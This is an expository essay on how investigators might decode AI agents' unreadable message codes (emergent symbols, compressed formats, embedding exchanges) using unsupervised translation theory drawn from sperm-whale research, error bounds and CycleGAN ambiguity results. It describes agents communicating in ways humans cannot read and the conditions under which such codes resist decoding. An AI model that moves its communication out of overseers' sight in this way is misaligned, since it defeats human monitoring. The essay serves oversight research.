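# Decoding AI agents' codes without a dictionary: evidence from unsupervised translation theory and animal communication

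## The problem: reading a code with no dictionary and no context

AI agents are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with little human direction. They often work in groups and have to exchange messages. Most messages are in English or another human language, but some are not. Agents can settle on symbols that nobody taught them, shorten English until a person no longer recognises it, or skip words and send each other lists of numbers. An agent code is any such system of messages that a person cannot read directly. Unsupervised translation is machine translation that learns from separate samples of two languages, without any example translations. Using it on agent codes is a recent idea, and much of the theory behind it comes from people who want to understand whales.

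Suppose an investigator has a log of messages between two agents. Each message has six symbols from an alphabet of 64, which allows about 69 billion different messages. One message is s13 s60 s44 s40 s40 s40. The investigator does not know what the agents were doing at the time, or what happened next.

The message is a real one from *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), in which Levy, Paradise and colleagues trained pairs of agents to tell photographs apart and recorded what one agent sent the other. The sender had been given a photograph that a human annotator captioned "A white table with a laptop and another monitor." The translation system, which had no list matching messages to captions, produced "A table with a laptop and a mouse." The investigator with only the log could not have done this. Levy and colleagues also had a large collection of English captions for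 the same kind of photograph, which helped considerably.

### Four kinds of help

Paired examples (also called parallel data) are messages matched with their correct translations. With enough of them, a decoder can build a dictionary. Two other messages that Levy and colleagues print both begin with s3. One is paired with a picture of a young man on a skateboard, the other with a picture of a man holding a cell phone. If both messages come from the same training run (each run produces its own code), s3 might mark a man, a person, or an upright shape in the middle of the picture. A few hundred more pairs would probably settle what it means.

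Grounding is knowledge of the situation in which an agent sent a message, or of what the message caused the receiver to do. An investigator with grounding would have no English translation of s13 s60 s44 s40 s40 s40, but would know that the sender was looking at a photograph of a desk with a laptop and that the receiver then picked that photograph out of ten. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, built a translator on this kind of knowledge. In one of their games, two cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection, and they exchange messages made of numbers to avoid a crash. The translator infers which situations would lead an agent to send each message and does the same for phrases that human players use. It then matches each message to the phrase that would leave a listener with the most similar belief about the situation. Levy and colleagues class this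 work with methods that need paired examples, while Andreas and colleagues write that they have none. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a decoder that knows the situation behind every message in both languages can almost construct the pairs itself.

A sample of target-language text on the same subject helps less and is easier to overlook. (The target is the known language, here English, and the source is the unknown code.) Levy and colleagues used image captions as their sample. No caption is paired with a message, but the decoder can learn from the collection that the code is about tables, skateboards and buses, and roughly how often each appears. Choosing those captions required knowing that the agents were looking at photographs.

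This leaves a general prior, a probability distribution over target-language texts that scores how plausible each one is as a translation. A large language model can supply one. The prior cannot show that s13 has anything to do with laptops, but it gives a very low score to a candidate dictionary that turns ten thousand messages into sentences like "a laptop rides a table down the street".

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, show how much ordinary knowledge such a score reflects. The language model GPT-3 rated "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times more likely than the same sentence with "father", though both are equally grammatical. A prior can also capture connections between sentences. GPT-3 assigned about equal probability to a sentence about a speaker returning from "the reef"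 and one about a speaker returning from "the ocean basin". When the next sentence mentioned sea turtles at the reef, the two sentences together were about 10,000 times more likely with "the reef" in the first.

A prior can also be adjusted to suit the speaker. Without a prompt, GPT-3 assigned "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about thirteen times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid". With "A sperm whale said:" in front, the squid sentence became more than 5,000 times as probable as the cheeseburger one. This prior is no longer purely general, because the added words identify the speaker.

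A code is hard to decode without paired examples or grounding. The problem is easier when the decoder has text on the same subject, and hardest when the decoder has only a general prior. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) opens with a pessimistic line from Ted Chiang's story about a linguist learning an alien language: "Recordings alone aren't sufficient." Chiang's linguist wants to talk with an alien, whereas someone investigating AI agents' codes has only the recordings.

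### Three kinds of agent code

How hard the log is to read also depends on where the code came from. An emergent code is one that agents invented during training because it helped them do a task together. The usual task is a referential game. In Lazaridou and colleagues' version, two neural networks see the same two images, but only the sender knows which is the target. The sender picks one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver uses it to choose an image. Both networks score 1 if the receiver chooses the target and 0 otherwise, and training makes the choices that led to a win more likely next time. The symbols mean nothing at the start, and no one ever assigns them meanings, so the receiver begins by guessing. By chance, the sender uses some symbol slightly more often for one kind of image, and the receiver does slightly better by treating that symbol as a hint. Over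 50,000 rounds of updates, this association becomes a convention. Levy and colleagues used the same idea with longer messages and nine distractors, which are wrong images shown alongside the target.

The game descends from the philosopher David Lewis. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes his point as being that a signal means only what the pair settles into. If both agents swapped s3 and s13 throughout, they would win exactly as often. Researchers can measure success without reading the messages, which is why Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) chose the game in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*. But a high score shows only that the messages work, and gives a decoder no clue to which symbol stands for what.

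A compact format starts from natural language and shortens it. Ordinary prose has a lot of redundancy, the predictable part of a message that compression removes. Anyone who reads "a man riding a skateboard down the" can almost guess the next word. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called CodeAgents that replaces agents' prose instructions and plans with structured lists and pseudocode. Accuracy improved and the agents used fewer tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write), so some of the prose had been unnecessary. In *Token Communication-Assisted Collaborative Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agents go further by first agreeing on a protocol with its own tokens, rules for combining them and some example messages with their encodings. The sender drafts a message in plain language, strips it down and transmits only the numbers of the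 protocol tokens, from which the receiver rebuilds the meaning. Without the protocol and its paired examples, an investigator has only the transmitted numbers, which contain less redundancy to exploit than English would.

It can be hard to tell a compact format from an emergent code. In an experiment from *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent sees the symptoms of a cube-shaped alien patient, another has the treatment manual, and every character they exchange takes time. One treatment is a gentle tone at all six faces for 12 seconds, beginning on the left. In an unsuccessful run, the model GPT 5.4 wrote this as "steady tone all6 from left 12g", which a reader can work out with some effort. In a more successful run, it wrote "@L12gA". The agents could already use English, and they reached such codes by discussing their results between rounds, without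 retraining. Carmeli and colleagues saw something similar when they allowed a model one word per image. For photographs, it coined words that an English speaker can largely interpret, such as "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", but for computer-generated arrangements of shapes it coined "Varok" and "Zylo", which English doesn't help to interpret.

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a word, text or image. Specialists often use the term only for the numbers that enter a model and call the later ones hidden states, but here it means both. Agents can send these lists directly. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) presents Interlat, a system in which an agent sends the hidden states from its last layer instead of text, and a small trained adapter fits them to the receiver. This is attractive because a hidden state has far more capacity than a token.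 Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, estimates that a single token carries at most 15 to 17 bits and that one hidden state has a raw capacity of over 40,000, though nobody knows how much of that capacity a given message uses.

An embedding has no symbols for a decoder to count and no obvious boundaries between units, but it can still carry content. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026), two agents each held one of the two facts needed to answer a quiz question, and one sent the other four embeddings. The receiver's accuracy was 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message from a different question. So the receiver was using the message's content, but the swap doesn't show what that content was.

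### What would count as a correct translation

No one is bilingual in English and an agent code, so no one can check a translation the way a bilingual speaker can check one from French. Goldwasser and colleagues faced the same problem with sperm whales. In their thought experiment, a "mermaid" fluent in both English and sperm whale communication serves as the ground-truth translator, and a correct translation is whatever she would have produced.

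The mermaid is imaginary, but her translations let us define error precisely. Let f(x) be a candidate's translation of message x and f⋆(x) be hers. The candidate's error is the probability that f(x) ≠ f⋆(x) for a message x drawn at random from the source. This measure is strict, since a translation with a mouse where hers has a monitor counts as fully wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues also allow a graded score between 0 and 1 for how far two translations differ in meaning. The graded score can never exceed the strict error, so any upper bound they prove on the strict error also applies to the graded score.

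Some messages will have no English equivalent. Sperm whales navigate by sonar, and a whale may have things to say about it that English has no words for. The mermaid then falls back on "(something about echolocation)", which counts as a correct translation. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect she could often do better, because people blind from birth understand verbs about seeing as accurately as sighted people do. Similarly, if s60 in an agent code marked some texture that the image network picks up and people never mention, the right translation would be "(something about texture)", and a fluent sentence about a laptop would be an error.

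Andreas and colleagues judge a translation by what it leads the listener to believe, rather than by whether it makes the listener act correctly. The two tests can give different translations. Suppose one language has a separate word for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size, and the sizes happen to make "few" the word that gets the listener to pull the right lever for a hexagon. Going by the listener's actions, "hexagon" translates as "few", even though "many" would give the listener a more accurate belief about the shape. Andreas and colleagues chose the belief test because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them, and an investigator reading a log also wants to understand them.

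Experiments need a substitute for the mermaid. Levy and colleagues used image captions, scoring each translation against the closest of the five that annotators had written for the image. This is reasonable but has a known flaw, because the annotators described the photograph and nobody knows how much of it the message was about.

### Why whales, and where the comparison could fail

Sperm whales exchange codas, which are short patterned series of clicks. Project CETI, a nonprofit that works off Dominica, aims to translate them with machine learning, and the four researchers behind the mermaid all belong to it. Their problem closely resembles the investigator's. They want to translate messages between outsiders without taking part, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that "there is no verifiable goal" by which they could discover a misunderstanding. They also cannot assume that the source resembles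 any human language. Unsupervised machine translation is an encouraging precedent, since systems had already learned to translate between English and French, and between the programming languages Python and Java, without paired examples. Goldwasser and colleagues then proved, for two simplified models of language, that the method can work on a far less familiar source if the source is complex enough and shares enough with the prior. Levy and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that theory, cite it and hope their results on agents will encourage work on animals.

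Project CETI plans to record whales' behaviour as well as their sounds, so that researchers can observe communication in context, a form of grounding, rather than rely on sound alone. Goldwasser and colleagues note that sound alone is cheaper to collect than sound with video, so it matters whether sound could be enough.

The comparison with human languages could fail in two ways. The first is that an agent code may lack the structure that translation relies on. A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues give the example of a code with "1" for left, "f" for face and "c" for corner. Someone who has worked out those parts can read "1c" without having seen it before. Their alien has 14 types of treatment, six faces and three intensities, so a decoder of a fully compositional code could learn 23 parts and read up to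 252 combinations, before counting durations. If every combination had its own arbitrary symbol, the decoder would have to identify each one from the few times it appears in the log. A referential game does not guarantee that the code will be compositional. Some of the senders that Lazaridou and colleagues trained used only two of the 100 available symbols and still won 99% of their games, so a detailed English sentence could not be a faithful translation of one of their messages.

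The other danger is that a code may have plenty of structure but describe things that people do not. Goldwasser and colleagues call this mismatch in subject matter between the source and existing English text the domain gap, and note that whales do not "talk" about smartphones. For agents, the gap may involve unexpected subjects. When Levy and colleagues made the distractors very similar to the target, so that agents had to distinguish a giraffe from other giraffes, the agents used fewer of their symbols. The researchers suspect that these agents had turned to features such as camera angle, background and object size. If so, a prior learned from human text would rate the correct translations as implausible, because people rarely write captions about camera angles, and a decoder that relied on this prior would choose a fluent sentence about giraffes instead.

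## Proofs that a translator can be learned without paired examples

Goldwasser and colleagues studied languages simple enough to prove theorems about, and derived upper limits on how often a translator learned only from untranslated messages and a prior will be wrong. The limits depend on the number of messages, the complexity of the translator, the richness of the source language and how closely that language agrees with the prior.

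### Picking the translator with the most plausible output

In this framework, the source language is a probability distribution, μ, over possible messages. The decoder receives m messages drawn independently from μ. It also has a fixed list of candidate translators, Θ, each of which turns every possible message into a target-language text, and it can look up the prior probability, ρ(y), of any text y.

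The decoder runs every candidate over all m messages, looks up the prior probability ρ of each output, multiplies these probabilities together and keeps the candidate with the largest product. Statisticians call this rule maximum likelihood. In practice, the decoder adds up log(1/ρ) and keeps the candidate with the smallest total, so one translation with a probability of one in a million adds as much to the total as two with a probability of one in a thousand each.

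Earlier unsupervised systems mostly tried to make their translations statistically resemble ordinary target text. This suits French and English, whose speakers discuss much the same things. Goldwasser and colleagues require only that the translated messages fall within what the prior allows, and the prior can also allow much that no whale ever expresses.

The framework rests on strong assumptions. Translation must be one-to-one, so two different messages never get the same translation. Otherwise, the method would select a translator that turned every message into the text with the highest prior probability. The ground-truth translator must also be among the candidates. Finally, the prior must never give a correct translation a probability of zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero and eliminates the true translator.

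Given these assumptions, learning the translator is mostly a matter of eliminating wrong candidates. Suppose that 1% of a wrong candidate's translations are texts the prior rules out completely. The chance that this candidate produces no such text in 1,000 messages is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the list has a million such candidates, about 43 will survive. After 2,000 messages, probably none will. In general, (1/γ) · ln(|Θ|/δ) messages are enough to eliminate, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that produces impossible texts more than a fraction γ of the time, where |Θ| is the number of candidates. Because of the logarithm, squaring the number of candidates only about doubles the number of messages needed.

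The surviving candidates are those whose mistakes rarely look impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues call these candidates "plausible ambiguities" and give the example of a translator that swaps "left" and "right". Elimination alone doesn't show that the survivors are nearly correct. To show that, the researchers had to specify what the languages are like, which they did in two ways.

### Who eats whom

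In a small example of the first model, an English speaker has four sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals). A Welsh speaker has three: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog".

"Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence and "eat" is in every English one, so they probably match. "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does. "Eog" is the only other animal in a sentence with "siarc", and "salmon" is the only other animal in a sentence with "sharks". This leaves "bennog" for "herring". The decoder also learns that Welsh puts the verb first. The result is roughly right, although "bwytaodd" actually means "ate".

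There are 24 ways to match three Welsh animal names to four English ones without repeats, and only one of them turns all three Welsh sentences into sentences on the English list. If the Welsh speaker had never mentioned sharks eating sharks, a second matching would also fit, in which "siarc" is salmon, "eog" is herring and "bennog" is mysidacea. Hearing the two remaining sentences more times would not show which matching is correct.

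The general version replaces the animals with a knowledge graph, in which each node is a thing and each arrow is a fact linking one thing to another. The target graph has n nodes, and each possible arrow is present with probability p. The source language covers r of those nodes, and the decoder does not know which. For each possible fact about them, the source copies the target graph with probability α. Otherwise, the source includes the fact with probability p, independently of the target. So α measures how closely the graphs agree, from 0 for unrelated graphs to 1 for complete agreement. Every source fact is equally likely to be a message.

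The prior spreads half of its probability over the facts in the target graph and the other half evenly over all possible sentences, so a true statement missing from the target graph makes the correct translator less likely but doesn't rule it out. If p and α are both one half, the correct translation of a source message is in the target graph 75% of the time and an incorrect one 50% of the time, and the decoder relies on this difference.

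Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the chosen translator's error is at most

O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m) ).

The O means "up to a constant factor". As before, n is the number of target nodes, r the number of source nodes, m the number of messages and α the common ground. The average number of arrows leaving a node, d, roughly measures how much the language expresses about each thing.

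Quadrupling the number of messages halves the second term. The first term does not contain m. Once the decoder has seen every fact in the source language, more messages only repeat them, and any ambiguity like the one between sharks and salmon remains. Only more facts per node or more common ground can reduce this term. Common ground matters more because α is squared, so if α is halved, it takes four times as many facts per node to keep the term the same.

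The paper's introduction mistakenly describes d as the average degree of the target graph. In the full theorem, d is p times r, which is the average degree of the source graph. The difference matters because the source may cover far fewer things than English does, and English facts about things the source never mentions do not help to decode it.

The full theorem also has large constants. Even with half of all possible arrows present and almost perfect agreement, it guarantees an error below 10% only once both languages have about 56,000 nodes. It is more useful for understanding what makes translation easier than for deciding how much data to collect.

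Later work on matching random graphs suggests that the first term isn't just a product of the proof. In *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for the Alignments of Partially Correlated Graphs*, Huang, Song and Yang (2024) studied pairs of graphs in which only a hidden subset of nodes have counterparts in the other graph. They found a minimum number of shared nodes below which no method can reliably match any fixed fraction of them. When the graphs are weakly correlated, this minimum grows with log n divided by the square of the correlation, and the correlation in the knowledge-graph model is exactly α. Their graphs are also more realistic in allowing partial overlap, which Goldwasser and colleagues left for future work, assuming instead that everything in the source language has a counterpart in the target.

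### Shared nonsense

The second model relies on some texts being nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". It makes no assumptions about the source language's sentence structure.

Start with a set P of target texts, and a subset T containing the correct translations of everything the source language might express. Then strike out each text at random with probability α, removing it from both sets. The source uses all its remaining texts equally often, and the prior is spread evenly over what remains of P. Here α is the share of texts that both languages exclude as nonsense, and it can be at most one half. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

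err ≤ (6/α) · max(1/m, 16/|T|) · ln(6|Θ|/δ),

where |T| is the number of texts in T.

The reasoning is close to the elimination argument above. A mistranslation produces text without regard to whether that text is nonsense, so it has a chance α of being nonsense. A candidate that is wrong on a fraction e of messages therefore produces nonsense on a fraction of about αe, and its chance of surviving m messages is roughly exp(−αem). To eliminate |Θ| such candidates, αem has to exceed ln|Θ|, which gives the bound apart from its constants. The same argument applies to |T|, because a small language allows few distinct mistakes, and a wrong candidate might by chance avoid nonsense in all of them.

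A wrong translation of one message may be the correct translation of another, in which case it can't be nonsense. The proof handles this by sorting the mistranslated messages into three groups, so that no wrong translation in a group is the correct translation of another message in that group. This weakens the result by only a constant factor.

The following calculation applies the formula to an agent code, a case that Goldwasser and colleagues did not consider. Suppose that a code has 64 symbols, as in the experiments of Levy and colleagues, that each symbol stands for a different one of 64 known words, and that the decoder only has to match symbols to words. The number of candidates is 64!, or about 10^89, and ln 64! ≈ 205. Let a tenth of all texts be shared nonsense (α = 0.1), and allow a 1% chance of failure (δ = 0.01) and an error of at most 0.1. The last factor in the bound is then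 about 212, and 6/α is 60. The decoder needs about 127,000 messages, and the language must contain about 2 million distinct texts. A slightly tighter bound in the proof reduces the number of texts required to 1.1 million.

A log of 127,000 messages is easy to obtain from agents that run all day. The requirement on the size of the language is harder to meet. Messages of three symbols allow only 262,144 combinations, which is too few even if the agents use them all. Messages of four symbols allow 16.8 million, of which the agents would have to use about one in eight.

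The number of messages needed also depends heavily on how many translators the decoder must consider. If the 64 words could come from a vocabulary of 10,000, the requirement rises to about 357,000 messages, which is still manageable. A neural network with a million parameters of 16 bits each would need about 6.7 billion messages. The requirement depends on description length, the number of bits needed to specify one translator among all the candidates. Goldwasser and colleagues are fairly optimistic about description length because a translator can be much simpler than a language model. It does not have to encode the fact that calves nurse from their mothers, for example, since the prior can supply that. They cite a leading translation system with 5 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

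With paired examples, the standard bound for learning from correct answers is (1/m) · ln(|Θ|/δ). For the 64-symbol code, this requires about 2,100 pairs, so learning without translations takes about 60 times as much data. The two bounds improve with m at the same rate, which is why an earlier workshop version, *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation for Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues, 2022), could describe the data required as "not significantly more" than for supervised translation. A factor of 60 matters for whale recordings, which are expensive, but less for messages between agents, which are cheap. The factor is roughly 6/α, so it falls to about 12 when half of all texts are nonsense.

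Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a lower limit of the same form. They constructed lists of candidates on which every method will almost certainly have an error of at least log|Θ| / (c · α · min(m, |T|)), where c is a constant. When messages are plentiful, the construction arranges them in rows of about 1/α messages. For each row, a candidate either translates every message correctly or shifts all the translations along by one place. If none of the texts in a row is nonsense, both versions are equally plausible and the decoder can only guess. On average, at least a quarter of the rows contain no nonsense.

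So no method could improve on the upper bound by more than a constant for such lists. But the constant c is at least 25 million in the proof, and the researchers did not try to reduce it. For the 64-symbol code, the lower limit is too close to zero to be useful in practice.

### Why richer languages are easier

In both models, a more complicated language is easier to decode because it gives the decoder more to check.

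In the knowledge graph, specifying a translator takes at most r log n bits, because each of the r source nodes is matched to one of n target nodes. The number of facts is about p times r². Doubling the number of things a language covers therefore doubles what the decoder has to work out and quadruples the facts it can use. The second model has a similar trade-off between the description length of the translator and α|T|, which is roughly the number of places where a mistake could produce nonsense. If a sender wins its referential game with two symbols, a decoder has almost nothing to check, however long the log is.

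The knowledge-graph version of this argument needs the code to be compositional. Each candidate translator translates a node once and uses that translation in every sentence. If each fact had its own arbitrary symbol, the number of candidates would grow as fast as the facts, with no advantage. A simpler model from Goldwasser and colleagues, in which sentences are paths through a branching tree of words, illustrates the same point. If the candidates include every one-to-one translator, the bound on the error is above 1 and guarantees nothing. If they include only word-for-word translators, the data needed grows a little faster than the vocabulary.

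Goldwasser and colleagues also argue informally that a wrong translator eventually gets caught in its own "web of deceit". In their example, a different adversary translates each paragraph of a text. Each adversary knows the correct translation but wants to get away with a wrong one. If only the first changes "reef" to "ocean basin", the next paragraph, which has turtles at the reef, no longer fits. If they all agree to write "basin", the text is consistent, but GPT-3 gave it a probability of about 10^−25, compared with 10^−22 for the correct version. The researchers presume that this is because turtles don't live deep in the ocean. The adversaries could replace the turtles, but then they would have to deal with all the other sentences about turtles too.

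I doubt a single example with a factor of a thousand is strong evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. It depends on the messages being connected. A log of unrelated image descriptions has fewer connections that could expose a wrong translator than a long conversation does.

### Experiments with made-up languages

Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models on randomly generated languages. For the knowledge graph, they used ten target nodes with about five arrows leaving each and, in most runs, nine source nodes, which allow 3.6 million possible translators. They scored every possible translator by counting how many of its translated messages were facts in the target graph. They repeated each run with 20 random seeds.

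The best-scoring translator made fewer errors as α rose from 0 through 0.33 and 0.66 to 1. With α fixed at 0.5 and the number of source nodes varied from one to ten, larger source languages gave more accurate translators, even though there were more candidates to choose from. At these sizes the theorem's limit on the error is far above 100%, so the experiment confirms the trend but cannot test the formula.

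The second model used 100,000 source sentences and a million target sentences, represented by numbers. The researchers secretly chose one of 100,000 random translators as the correct one. Each message eliminated every candidate that translated it into nonsense. The average error of the remaining candidates fell with more messages and with more shared nonsense. By a rough calculation, each message eliminates about a tenth of the wrong candidates when α = 0.1, leaving about three after 100 messages. When α = 0.5, 17 messages should leave fewer than one.

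This was an easy test because a random translator agrees with the correct one on about one sentence in a million, so every wrong candidate mistranslated nearly every sentence. Real decoders have to reject candidates that get most of a code right but confuse a few symbols, and these candidates produce nonsense much less often.

### Where real codes depart from the models

In both models every message is equally common, which makes the task harder than usual because the decoder cannot match frequent messages with frequent sentences. Real languages have very uneven frequencies, which Goldwasser and colleagues list as a subject for future work.

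Yang, Barkoczi and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition*, studied a related problem, which is when a system can learn to transcribe speech from recordings and unrelated text. They found that two conditions are together sufficient. The first is that each sound depends only on its own label (a phoneme, say), in the same way wherever it occurs. The second is that the labels differ in how often they appear at each position in a sequence, so that no label's pattern of frequencies is a mixture of the others'. On transcripts from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of recorded English, the measure of this difference was about 0.0003, where zero would mean that some labels could not be told apart. Yang and colleagues take this to be safely above zero, though such a small value makes their limit on the error weak.

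They also show that both conditions are necessary if one assumes nothing else. If either fails, a model could reproduce the statistics of the recordings perfectly and still label them wrongly. This doesn't contradict the results for uniform languages. Their proof that the frequency condition is necessary uses an example in which each label is independent of its neighbours, whereas the knowledge-graph decoder depends on which things occur together. A real agent code would probably offer clues from both frequency and co-occurrence.

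The assumption that the shared nonsense is random is harder to defend. The proofs require the list of candidate translators to be fixed before the plausible texts are randomly chosen. For the tree model, Goldwasser and colleagues explain that an adversary who already knew the plausible texts could shuffle them among themselves, making the translations wrong but no less plausible. Nobody designs translators this way, but the real world isn't random either, and a wrong translator may happen to preserve its regularities and symmetries.

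*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) makes a related objection in astrolinguistics, the study of how to communicate with extraterrestrials. It argues that no amount of passive observation rules out silently attaching a word to the wrong thing, which it calls the "kangaroo effect" after the apocryphal story of Captain Cook's expedition asking what the animal was called. In simulations of 50 random worlds, a learner that set up situations in which rival interpretations disagreed ended with no undetected mistranslations. An investigator with only a log cannot set up such situations. Still, when their assumptions hold, the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues limit how common such errors are, though they do not rule out every one. Three of those four researchers, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, have since gone further, arguing in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*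 (2025) that even checking a translator may require no interaction if the language is complex enough.

The assumption about the prior can also fail. In the second model, a prior that rules out even one correct translation eliminates the true translator. This could happen with agents like those that may have been describing camera angles. One remedy is to train the language model on more text about the source's world, such as oceanic research for whales. Another is to put a description of the speaker in front of each translation, as with the sperm whale and the squid. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a translator could eventually write this description itself. If it concluded that whales measure time in naps, and that a particular whale's naps last nine minutes, it could explain this once, and "Wow, I just dove for 6 naps" would become both plausible and understandable.

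The idea is appealing, but it can make a wrong translator harder to detect. The researchers' own sample description includes the claim that whales "tend to exaggerate times", which could also be used to explain away mistranslated numbers. A fair accounting would include the length of the description in the translator's description length, so that each such claim increases the total.

One-to-one translation is unrealistic for many codes. Nobody could reconstruct a recording of a whale from an English sentence, and the same is true of a hidden state with tens of thousands of bits. For such cases an appendix sketches a lossy version, which allows different messages to share a translation. Each candidate then comes with a second component, φ, that tries to guess the original message x from its translation f(x). The decoder minimises the average over all messages of

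−log ρ(f(x)) − (1/λ) · log φ(x | f(x)).

The first part penalises implausible translations, the second penalises lost information, and λ sets the balance between them. When λ is close to zero, the decoder allows no information loss and the rule reduces to the original one. When λ is very large, only plausibility counts, and every message might be translated as "Hello". Goldwasser and colleagues prove no error bound for this version, and acknowledge that even defining success for it is difficult.

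Finally, the theorems assume that the decoder has unlimited computation. They show that the messages contain enough information to identify a good translator, but not how to find it. Scoring 3.6 million candidates is quick, but scoring all 10^89 candidates for a 64-symbol code is impossible, so a practical decoder needs a shortcut. For large random graphs, which resemble the first model, whether a shortcut exists may depend on the common ground. *Computational thresholds in high-dimensional statistics* (2025) reviews results on pairs of sparse graphs. Efficient methods can match part of the two graphs if their correlation is above about 0.58 and there are enough arrows per node. Below that correlation, a broad class of efficient methods cannot even detect whether the graphs are related.

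## Proofs that the right translation may not be unique or findable

The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues rely on chance to expose wrong translators, which may go undetected when the subject matter has a regular pattern. Suppose an agent reports room temperatures by sending a single number x. Its numbers follow a bell curve centred on μ = 20, and so do the temperatures in a large collection of English reports. The decoder could read each number as it stands, or it could read x as 2μ − x, which turns 17 into 23 and 23 into 17. Because the bell curve is symmetric about 20, the translated numbers would still have the right frequency at every value. The decoder would report every cold room as warm, and a longer log would not reveal the mistake.

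Symbols can have the same problem. In the alien-patient game of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, agents name the six faces of a cube. If the left and right faces needed the same treatments equally often, a decoder could swap the symbols for "left" and "right" throughout the log without changing any count. If all six faces were interchangeable in this way, the log would fit all 720 ways of naming them equally well.

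### Rearrangements that preserve the statistics

Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a measure-preserving automorphism. It is an invertible map h from the set of messages to itself such that, for every set A of messages, h(x) is as likely to fall in A as x is. If T is the true translator, then applying T to h(x) instead of x gives a wrong translator whose output has the same distribution as T's. Comparing that output with a sample of English cannot distinguish the two translators, and neither can a prior, because both translators produce equally plausible text on average.

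Much of the theory concerns CycleGAN, a system that learns to turn one kind of image into another, such as horses into zebras, from unpaired collections of each. It trains one network for each direction. Each network's output must look like real images of its target kind, and an image translated there and back must return unchanged. A wrong translator can pass this round-trip check by undoing its own mistake on the way back. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that combining any perfect solution with an automorphism gives another perfect solution. They also proved the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one automorphism. So CycleGAN has as many perfect solutions as the source has automorphisms, counting the one that changes nothing. Grover, Chute and colleagues (2020), in *AlignFlow*, built a translator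 that is exactly invertible by design, and acknowledged that this reduces the ambiguity without provably removing it.

Automorphisms usually exist for continuous messages such as embeddings. Shrestha and Fu proved in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2024) that there is a continuous automorphism whenever the messages have a continuous probability density that is positive throughout a region without holes. For a bell curve, flipping the curve around its center is an automorphism. A lopsided curve also has one, which swaps the 10th percentile with the 90th, the 20th with the 80th, and so on.

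Neural networks do learn these maps. Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate a collection of handwritten digits into the same collection, so the correct translation was to leave every digit unchanged. The network instead learned to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

For discrete messages, a non-trivial automorphism exists if any two messages are equally likely. A log in which most messages appear once would therefore be hopeless to decode if the decoder could assign any translation to each whole message. A decoder that translates symbol by symbol has much less freedom. Exchanging s3 and s13, for example, changes every message that contains either one, and it preserves the statistics only if each changed message is exactly as common as the original. This is another reason why compositional codes are easier to decode.

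### Preferring the simplest translator

CycleGAN often works despite all this. *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (Galanti, Wolf and Benaim, 2017) suggests that this is because the right translator is usually the simplest one that matches the distributions, meaning the one that needs the fewest network layers. Most rearrangements need more layers, so a network with just enough for the right translator cannot express them. A deeper network can, so extra depth can do more harm here than when a network learns from paired examples.

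Galanti and colleagues' own example shows that preferring the simplest map doesn't always identify the right one. The task is to map the points of one line segment to a parallel segment. Infinitely many maps spread the points evenly over the target, but a network with two hidden units can express only two of them. One sends each point straight across. The other is the mirror-image map again, which flips the segment end to end and is just as simple. They expect near-perfect symmetries to be rare in natural data. That may be true of photographs, but simplicity doesn't help with a dictionary of arbitrary symbols, because a dictionary with "left" and "right" exchanged is the same length as the correct one.

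The simplest translator can be the wrong one. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari, 2019) reports a test of CycleGAN on two sets of images. In one set, 0s were on the left and 1s on the right. In the other, the positions were swapped. A translator could either change the digit without moving it or move the digit without changing it. CycleGAN always changed the digit. It scored 99.9% when the researchers counted that as correct and 0% when they wanted the digit moved. The images were the same in both cases, so CycleGAN could not have learned from them which translation the researchers wanted.

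To single out one translator, De Bézenac and colleagues assign a cost to every possible pairing of a source item with a target item, then choose the translator with the lowest total cost among those that match the distributions. For continuous data and a broad class of costs, exactly one translator qualifies. Their system scored 83.4% on the second task with a cost chosen to favour moving the digit, but choosing that cost required already knowing the intended translation.

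Benaim, Galanti and Wolf (2017), in *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation*, use the ambiguity to flag translations that may be wrong. After training one translator, they train a second to match the target distribution too, while disagreeing with the first as much as possible. If the true translator is close to one that the network can express, the first translator's error is at most the largest possible disagreement plus a small remainder. A large disagreement shows that a very different translation also fits the data. A small disagreement is weaker evidence that no such translation exists, because training may have failed to find it.

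### Adding labels or a single paired example

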